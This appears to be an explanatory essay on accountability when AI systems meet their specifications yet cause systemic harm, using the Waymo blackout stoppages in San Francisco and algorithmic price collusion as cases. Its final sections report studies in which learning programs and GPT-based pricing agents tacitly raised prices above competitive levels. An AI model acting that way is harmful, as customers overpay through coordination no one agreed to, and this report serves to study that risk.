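# Accountability for systemic harm from autonomous AI systems that meet their specifications

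## What it means to meet a specification and still cause harm

An autonomous AI system makes decisions without a person controlling each one. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats autonomy as a spectrum. At the upper end, people hand over both the decision and the resulting action, as with a driverless car. At the lower end, the system only advises, as when a program recommends treatments to a hospital doctor, who can follow or ignore the advice. Pricing software can fall almost anywhere on the spectrum, depending on how often a person checks the prices before customers see them.

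The developer of an autonomous AI system builds it to a specification, the written requirements for its design and testing. The deployer, sometimes the same company, puts the system to use. A system can meet its specification and still cause harm, as driverless taxis did when they stopped in San Francisco's streets during the blackout of December 2025. The people affected may never have used the system. When nobody can point to a broken part, it is hard to decide who must answer to them, and for what.

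### Built as written, and written right

A product conforms when it meets its written requirements. Engineers establish this by verification, which NASA treats in its systems engineering handbook as proof that a product conforms to its requirements or specifications. Each requirement is a "shall" statement, such as "the vehicle shall stop within 20 metres from 50 km/h", and the engineers show by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product satisfies it. A system that passes and also meets the technical rules for its kind is conformant. If those rules are legal, the usual word is "compliant".

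In NASA's account, validation shows that the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders. Engineers test the product under realistic or simulated conditions and compare it with a description of how people will operate it. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm reduced verification to the question "am I building the product right?" and validation to "am I building the right product?", and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

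A lift can meet its specification and still fail a passenger. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Suppose the specification required an average wait of no more than 40 seconds. If 999 passengers wait 30 seconds each and the executive waits 30 minutes, the average is just under 32 seconds, so the lift passes verification. Validation might have caught the problem, but only if somebody had thought to ask about the longest wait as well as the average.

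Every specification leaves something out, and for autonomous systems the omissions are larger. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace the gap to three causes, all of which are present in city driving. The surroundings are too varied to describe in full, and they keep changing. The system itself is complex and hard to predict. It also takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement, such as what to do when no completely safe option exists.

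Machine learning lets a developer train a network on pictures of pedestrians instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, but the network may not behave as intended. In Burton and colleagues' illustration, a network assigns an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a person could not tell the frames apart. Without a written requirement to check against, the developer must find another way to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention.

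### Three ways for harm to come about

A component can fail, as when a brake line leaks or a sensor returns nothing. In a famous case, a rubber seal gave way in the cold and led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the weakness, so the broken seal only begins to explain the loss.

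A specification can permit harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States that used each patient's past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because of long-standing inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy would produce it. The harm did not depend on a malfunction, because a model that estimated costs perfectly would have passed a test of those estimates and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

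Systems can also cause harm in combination, even when each one's specification is sound. For example, a street might have 100 homes, each with a car charger that draws 7 kilowatts and switches on at midnight, when the cheap night tariff begins. The transformer that serves the street can carry 400 kilowatts. Each charger passes its tests, and fifty can run together without trouble. But when all 100 start at once, they draw 700 kilowatts and the street loses power. Testing a single charger would not reveal this problem, because the charger's requirements don't include the transformer's limit.

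Safety researchers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it has a simple description at the level of the whole system but an awkward one, or none, at the level of the parts. Kroll and colleagues conclude that accidents can occur even when every component follows its functional specification. They apply this to AI, where a model's scores on benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment describe a component and are necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. Evidence about a component can also mislead when the component is used in a new setting. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The subsystem had key differences in the airliner, nobody told the pilots about them, and fatal accidents followed.

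The chargers can fairly be described as another permissive specification, since somebody ought to have written a limit for the street, but they differ from the health model in who could have corrected the specification. The health model's developer could have changed the model's target from cost to need. No charger company can write requirements for other firms' chargers on the same street, and the electricity company, which could set a limit for the street, does not build chargers. A fleet of vehicles under one operator is a mixed case, because one firm controls every vehicle.

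*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI failures come about, points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. Whether it is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. Investigators therefore have to trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or their interaction before they blame the objective.

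Accountability for systems that meet their specifications is about harmful combinations of such systems and specifications that permit harm. Component failure is relevant mainly as a contrast, because most people look for it first when something goes wrong.

### Systemic harm

Systemic harm arises from the combined behaviour of several systems, people and institutions, rather than from the failure of one component. The dark street and the health model are both examples. The model's cost estimates caused harm because spending on care was unequal and the estimates were used to allocate care.

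Other definitions are stricter. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that definitions of systemic risk tend to stress large scale, possible irreversibility, a tendency to cascade, and collective damage that can exceed the sum of individual harms. By that standard, one street without power for a night would hardly count. For accountability, though, a harm's origin is a more useful test than its scale, because a small harm with no broken part raises the same problem of who should answer for it as a large one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) instead limits the subject to effects that emerge when several AI agents act and communicate, and says research on these effects is only beginning.

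Rules that sort AI systems one at a time into risk classes are poorly suited to this kind of harm. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that such rules treat risk as a property of a single system, and that companies adapt to the classes, so compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz bases this argument on complex systems theory and offers no measurements of how often it happens.

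### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People use "accountability" loosely for almost any good quality, from openness to decency. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gave it a narrower meaning that much later work on algorithms has borrowed. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body with standing to judge the actor, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

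Scholars had disagreed about whether the last element, the possibility of a sanction, was necessary. Bovens keeps it because that possibility, even if nobody ever imposes a sanction, separates giving an account from merely providing information. The consequences can include a resignation, a veto or a ruined reputation as well as fines. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

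Transparency and participation do not meet this definition of accountability, though they are often substituted for it. A company that publishes safety data is being transparent, and a forum may well need the data, but publication alone does not make the company answer to anyone in particular. Consulting residents before a launch lets them take part in a decision, but accountability requires somebody to examine afterwards what the company did.

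Bovens was writing about European public authorities. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply his scheme to machine learning through four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. "For what" is the difficult question when a system meets its specification, because if the developer is accountable only for meeting the specification, passing the test is a complete defence even if the system causes harm.

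Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, explains that accountability cannot solve this problem alone because it is mainly a way to check conduct against standards people have already settled, not a way to choose those standards. Lechterman also cites a finding that the World Bank was remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A developer can likewise answer in detail to the customer who ordered a system but not at all to other people the system affects. A forum judging a system that meets its specification therefore needs a standard besides the specification, and affected people need a forum where the developer must answer to them.

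*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company disclosed no risk of that type in its annual filings immediately before and after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a harm which falls on everyone leaves no single victim able to hold the company to account. Their category only overlaps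 with systemic harm. Also, because the filings exist to inform investors, the 2% reflects which harms companies expect to lose money on rather than which harms they know about.

Moral responsibility is a separate matter of who deserves blame or praise. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Someone who meets none of these conditions may still have to give an account, as in Lechterman's examples of harm by a person's subordinate, pet or technological artefact. Some philosophers disagree and make responsibility a precondition of accountability, but on their view there might be nobody to question about a systemic harm.

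Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate for harm. People often confuse it with responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes. On the street with the chargers, the electricity company might have to explain itself to a regulator and an insurer might have to pay for the spoiled food, even if nobody deserved blame. It is also possible that no one has to pay and the injured person bears the loss, which Burton and colleagues call a liability gap.

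### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in modern government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended it to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she found it. No one person makes all the decisions when a company develops software. Separate groups of engineers write the parts, often building on code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs. Hardware adds faults that are hard to tell from faults in the code.

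A responsibility gap is a case where harm has occurred and no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Matthias, who introduced the idea for learning machines, starts from an older rule that the operator is responsible for the results while a machine runs as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes. The rule works because the manual, whether written or implicit, lets the operator predict and so control what the machine will do. When a machine changes its own rules during use, the operator loses that control and the manufacturer doesn't regain it. Matthias concludes that neither can then be justly blamed, though other philosophers dispute that such gaps exist.

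Accountability for systemic harm takes four kinds of work. The first is recognising the harm, if possible before deployment, when tests of single components may show no sign of it. The second is setting and enforcing limits that cover the whole population of systems. These limits also provide a standard for judging a system that met its specification. The third is assigning responsibility after an incident, which investigators and courts have to do among contributors who may all have followed the rules. The fourth is repairing the harm by compensating the people who bore it and changing the deployment so that it does not happen to them again.

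## A robotaxi fleet in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops and deploys driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other American cities. When a large part of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, hundreds of its cars were on the streets, and many of them stopped at junctions and stayed there. Waymo says the cars were waiting, as designed, for answers from its staff, who had more requests than they could handle. Its explanation does not involve a broken sensor or a software crash.

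### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The power company, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the outage began at 1:09 pm and traced it to a fire at one of its substations. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage peaked about two hours later and affected some 130,000 customers. Roughly 30% of the city was dark, including its traffic lights.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance staff that it can go. According to Waymo (2024), the agent can look through the car's cameras, rewind the footage and see a 3D model of what the car has detected. The agent answers the request but does not steer. Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had set up these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment,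 and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo's system worked for several hours in this blackout too, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid driverless rides, that at about 5 pm the cars' requests to its agents rose far above their usual volume and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark junctions until an agent replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

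The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) gave the commission the city's side, writing also for the fire, police and emergency management departments. Fire department records identify three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other units could get in.
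- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. The city's account gives no outcome for the patient.
- At a fire in Chinatown, to which the department sent crews at 5:32 pm, a Waymo car fully blocked a street and held up one of the units. A dispatcher who rang Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

The overload does not explain all three, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the time Waymo gives for the surge in requests.

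Dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes altogether, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The city had had the same problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

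Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and its cars then had to park or return to a depot, many of them presumably passing through more junctions where the traffic lights were out.

### Cars and stoppages

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 of its cars entered the affected area in those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, and the average was nearly two stoppages per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its summary of a later hearing, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but that figure probably refers to stoppages.

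The commission defines a stoppage as a halt of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. The Transportation Authority counted at least 63 of these retrievals, though Waymo notes that some of the cars were parked out of the flow of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four.

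The total of 1,593 is an imperfect measure of the harm. Waymo points out that it includes stops with other causes, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle in a jam. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that it leaves out stalls shorter than two minutes, which can also back up traffic when the lights are out.

City records list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks these numbers are too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also admits that it cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage, which would have slowed traffic anyway. The evidence is good for particular obstructions,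 such as the one that delayed the ambulance, but weak for how much of the evening's congestion Waymo caused.

### How proper requests fill a queue

A fleet can get stuck even when every car behaves as designed, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in a blackout. Each moving car meets a dark signal every 5 minutes and sends the staff a request at 20% of these signals, which makes 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 requests per car per minute. The staff can clear 12 requests a minute.

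At first all 1,000 cars are moving and send 40 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 28 a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, however, so the flow falls as the queue lengthens. If Q is the number of cars waiting, the queue stops growing when new requests match what the staff can clear:

0.04 × (1,000 − Q) = 12

This gives Q = 700, so only 300 cars are still moving. A car that joins the queue waits 700 ÷ 12, or about 58 minutes. The queue reaches about 230 cars after ten minutes and about 640 after an hour.

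Yet the same staff would look more than enough on an ordinary day. If each car sent one request every 200 minutes, the fleet would send 5 a minute, less than half of what the staff can clear. A single car tested at a dark signal would also do well, because an agent would be free to answer within seconds. The staff's time is a shared resource, like the transformer on the street with the car chargers, and it runs out only when many cars need it at once.

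The outcome changes with the size of the staff, the share of signals that prompt a request, and the size of the fleet:

| Change to the example | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 58 minutes |
| Staff clear 24 requests a minute | 400 | 17 minutes |
| Staff clear 40 requests a minute | No lasting queue | Short |
| Cars send requests at 10% of signals | 400 | 33 minutes |
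| Cars send requests at 6% of signals | No lasting queue | Short |
| Fleet of 2,000 cars | 1,700 | 142 minutes |
| Fleet of 300 cars | No lasting queue | Short |

Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars stopped in the road. Clearing the queue through hiring alone would take more than three times as many people, most of them idle on a normal day. Cutting requests below 6% of signals would also clear it, without any hiring. With the original staff and rate of requests, only 300 cars can keep moving no matter how many are on the street, so every car beyond the first 300 ends up in the queue. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the engineers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings proposed additional permit requirements for operators whose fleets pass a certain size, and this limit is one reason to take their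 proposal seriously.

About 7,000 crossings among 829 cars come to roughly eight per car over the whole day, far fewer than the example's one every five minutes. The example also ignores how stopped cars obstruct each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. A boxed-in car can't act on an answer, so staff may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent of the rest. Smith also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that companies in this industry are poor at sorting and reassigning requests once there are too many, which would make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would.

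The order in which staff answer requests also matters because a car in front of an ambulance does far more harm than one on an empty street. In the example, 700 cars wait whichever request the staff take first, but a company that could tell which cars were doing the most harm could answer those requests first and reduce the harm without shortening the queue.

Researchers had described this kind of overload well before the blackout. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. It used the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. The formula gives the probability that a caller has to wait, based on the average number and length of calls. Goodall assumed five minutes of help per request and one request per 397 hours of driving, the rate at which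 Waymo's test cars in California disengaged in 2018. Under those assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and the national workforce would be far too small if all of them needed an operator at once. Staffing based on averages works only when requests have unrelated causes, and a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason.

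### Whether the cars met their specification

The fleet appears to have met its specifications, but this is partly an inference, because outsiders know the design mainly from Waymo's descriptions. Going by those descriptions, the cars behaved as the company intended at each step. They recognised the dark signals, treated them as four-way stops, requested confirmation when uncertain and waited for it. A Waymo representative also told city supervisors that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That figure does not cover harms other than crashes, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

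Waymo also continued to comply with the rules for its passenger service. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved its expansion to more of the state in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout and the risk to its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff replied that they had reviewed only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan was complete, and that the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees safe operation on public roads. Their finding of compliance therefore gives little information about how the cars behaved on 20 December.

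Smith raises a more basic doubt about whether the cars meet the level of automation usually assigned to them. The levels come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the usual label for Waymo's cars, the system must work without such a person. If it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

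Earlier in 2025 Smith had written that he did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait for remote assistance. He accepts level 4 if they keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, but he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Waymo has since partly answered the question by confirming that some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent replied. A careful human driver might also hesitate at such a junction, but would be unlikely to wait several minutes when the way was clear.

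Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggesting that a Waymo car arguably drops to level 2, at which a human is the driver, for the few tens of seconds in which it seeks help. Waymo maintains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents only advise and that the driving system can reject their suggestions. This is a fair reply to the idea that the agents are drivers, and it also makes level 3 an awkward fit, because nobody is standing by to take over the driving. It is a weaker reply to Smith, who is concerned about where the car stands while it waits.

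Much of the disagreement arises because J3016 sets no minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith has pressed for four years for one that would exclude some stops. If it ruled out waiting in a live lane, the cars that did so would have failed to meet level 4, and the blackout would look more like an ordinary case of a product that failed to meet its specification. The rule would also have helped that night, since a car at the kerb rarely blocks a fire engine. But because it would apply to each car separately, hundreds of cars could still have queued for an answer while their passengers were stuck.

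### The hearing and the changes to the software

At a conference before the state commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stoppages, but still claimed that such data are confidential.

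On 2 March a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on the blackout. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who had called for it, opened by acknowledging that the city has no power to regulate Waymo. The company's representatives apologised and agreed with officials that Waymo relied too much on first responders to move its cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, as accepting "full responsibility for the communication gaps". KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* also quotes his concession that "we did not perform well". These admissions were mainly about communication with the city. In its January filing, Waymo had maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission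 to address in its new rules.

Waymo's representatives would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators the company has in relation to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Two weeks earlier Waymo had said publicly that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, but that does not show how many were available to San Francisco on the evening of the blackout. The Taxi Workers Alliance listed other omissions, including the number of confirmation requests, the response times and the number of cars that stalled while waiting for confirmation. Without these numbers nobody outside the company can work out how long the queue really was or check whether a larger staff would have prevented it. An investigation that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published later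 that month criticised the whole industry for its lack of transparency about remote assistance, which suggests that other operators are no more open.

Waymo has made two main changes to its software. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at every dark signal that would once have prompted a request. In the invented example, this is equivalent to reducing the share of signals with a request to below 6%, the cheapest way to clear the queue. Waymo told the supervisors that it had also increased training for its hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency.

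Reducing the checks could make the cars less safe if the checks were catching mistakes. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars could have avoided the jams without the extra layer of confirmation, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). The Taxi Workers Alliance cites people who wrote online that they had seen Waymo cars drive through dark junctions that evening without stopping. Those reports are anecdotes passed on by a competitor, but Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car not to go, which would settle whether the checks were catching mistakes.

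The new software deals with dark signals, but other events can also stop many cars at once. After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). When forecasters expected more heavy rain and very high tides the following week, the company agreed to stop service before the storm arrived (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Stopping early keeps cars from getting stuck whatever the cause, but it requires a warning,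 and there was none before the substation fire.

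## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Pricing programs belong to competing firms, so no single firm controls how they behave together, whereas Waymo controls its whole fleet and could cut the requests from every car with one software change. A pricing program's specification is usually some version of "maximise the owner's profit". Two programs can both meet it and raise prices above the competitive level without any contact between the two firms. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, an idea that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates to around 2015.

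### Why a price cut stops paying

Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, face each other across a road and together sell 20,000 litres a day. Each can charge a high price, which earns 10 cents a litre after costs, or a low price, which earns 6 cents. At equal prices they split the customers evenly. If one is cheaper, it sells 18,000 litres and the other sells 2,000. A's daily profit depends on both prices:

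| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | €1,000 | €200 |
| A charges low | €1,080 | €600 |

On any single day, A and B each earn more at the low price, whatever the other does. Both therefore charge the low price and earn €600, which is the competitive outcome.

But the stations compete every day, and each can see the other's posted price. Suppose both charge the high price, but if either cuts, both charge the low price for the next two days before going back up. If A cuts for one day, it gains €80 that day and then loses €400 on each of the next two, a net loss of €720. So neither station cuts its price, and drivers pay 4 cents a litre more.

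The threat works only if B reacts quickly. If B took ten days to notice A's price cut, A would gain €800 before losing €800, and any longer delay would make the cut profitable. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes nearly eliminates this delay.

### Programs that learn to retaliate

Nobody has to write that rule into the software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can learn something like it by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of machine learning in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round it corrects one entry:

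new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much profit in the next round counts compared with profit now. With δ = 0.95, the value in the main simulations, staying at the high price forever is worth 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = €20,000 to station A. Cutting the price for a day, then earning €600 on each of the next two days before returning to the high price, is worth €19,339, about 3% less, so a program whose estimates are roughly right will leave the price high.

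In the main simulations, two programs chose at the same time from 15 possible prices, knowing only the prices from the round before. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured extra profit on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (monopoly). The programs earned between 70% and 90%. At the petrol stations, 85% would mean €940 a day instead of €600. Extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

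To check whether the high prices simply reflected poor learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. Over 95% of such cuts lost money for the program that made them. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made future profits count for little, most of the extra profit disappeared, as one would expect if the prospect of retaliation had been keeping prices high.

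Prices can also rise without any retaliation. If station A goes from the low price to the high one, it loses 8,000 of its 10,000 litres when B stays low, but none when B raises its price on the same day. A program that ignores B's price will underestimate how much drivers care about price, and will set A's price too high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that errors in estimating demand can push prices above the competitive level, and tests this on a model of demand fitted to American rental housing. An investigator looking for retaliation in such a program would find none, even though tenants would be overpaying.

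### The doubts about real markets, and German petrol

Critics have good reasons to doubt that Q-learning programs would collude in practice. In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, which is eight years at five minutes a round. A competitor could exploit them in the meantime. They also learn strategies specific to one opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. When one firm entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable.

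Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start rising long before learning is complete, and that programs paired with new rivals settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, with somewhat lower profits. These results make the delay less of an obstacle, but they come from simulated markets.

The best-known field evidence is from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways, so they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect. They found that margins rose only at stations with a competitor nearby, and that in markets with two stations,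 margins rose only if both had adopted. In a 2020 draft, they estimated the rise in those two-station markets at 28%.

This pattern is hard to explain as better management, because software that only forecast demand well should also have helped a station with no competitors, or one whose competitors hadn't adopted it. However, the study can't show what the programs had learned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's authors, also discusses collusion among firms that adopt the same software, with the supplier as the hub. That would be a different problem from two programs learning separately, and easier for the law to address.

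### Language models as pricing agents

A language model is already trained when a firm starts using it, so the objection about eight years of learning doesn't apply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a simulated market much like Calvano's. The agents set prices for 300 rounds and could see each other's past prices but not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the competitor being a machine.

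The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned coordinating with a rival. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

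The agents also wrote plans for the next round. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This experiment is better evidence than the written plans alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be what determines its choices.

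In a 2026 version of the study, the result held with the newer GPT-5.2, with unequal demand for the two products, and with different kinds of pricing agent in the same market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided product markets among themselves without communicating directly. The evidence is still narrow. The main experiment by Fish and colleagues had only two sellers, both using the same model, so the GPT-4 result is not a reliable forecast for a market with twenty shops.

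However, firms are already adopting generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among them.

### A law that looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The equivalent rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom require an agreement or a "concerted practice" between firms. Two rivals who watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own generally break none of these laws.

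Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this leniency: people find it extremely difficult to keep prices up without talking to each other, and a good remedy is hard to devise. Learning software weakens the first reason, but a remedy is still hard to devise because a judge who can order competitors to stop meeting can hardly order a petrol station to ignore a rival's posted prices.

If a court questioned the two firms, both would probably answer that they had told their software to maximise profit, as any firm may. That would be true, and the customers who overpaid would have no legal standard for calling the answer inadequate. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But Glad was talking about whether firms understand their own pricing technology, and a firm could understand its program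 perfectly without having made an agreement with anyone.

Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a manager. It could force a price cut and watch for retaliation. But their re-pairing experiment suggests that this test could miss collusion, because a program may look fairly competitive against a stand-in and collude only with the rival it learned alongside. The authority would need both firms' programs, and it would still need a rule that made the retaliation unlawful.

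### RealPage and the pooling of rivals' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. One of them, Willow Bridge, manages more than 240,000 homes. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases every day, including how many tenants had renewed and at what price, and RealPage used the data in its recommendations to competing landlords.

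The department alleged that the landlords broke the law by sharing this information and by agreeing with RealPage to align their prices by using the software as designed. A prosecutor could cite licence contracts and a flow of confidential data as evidence, but two pricing programs that learn separately leave neither.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). Under the terms (Justice Department, 2025), the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with limited exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. A judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026).

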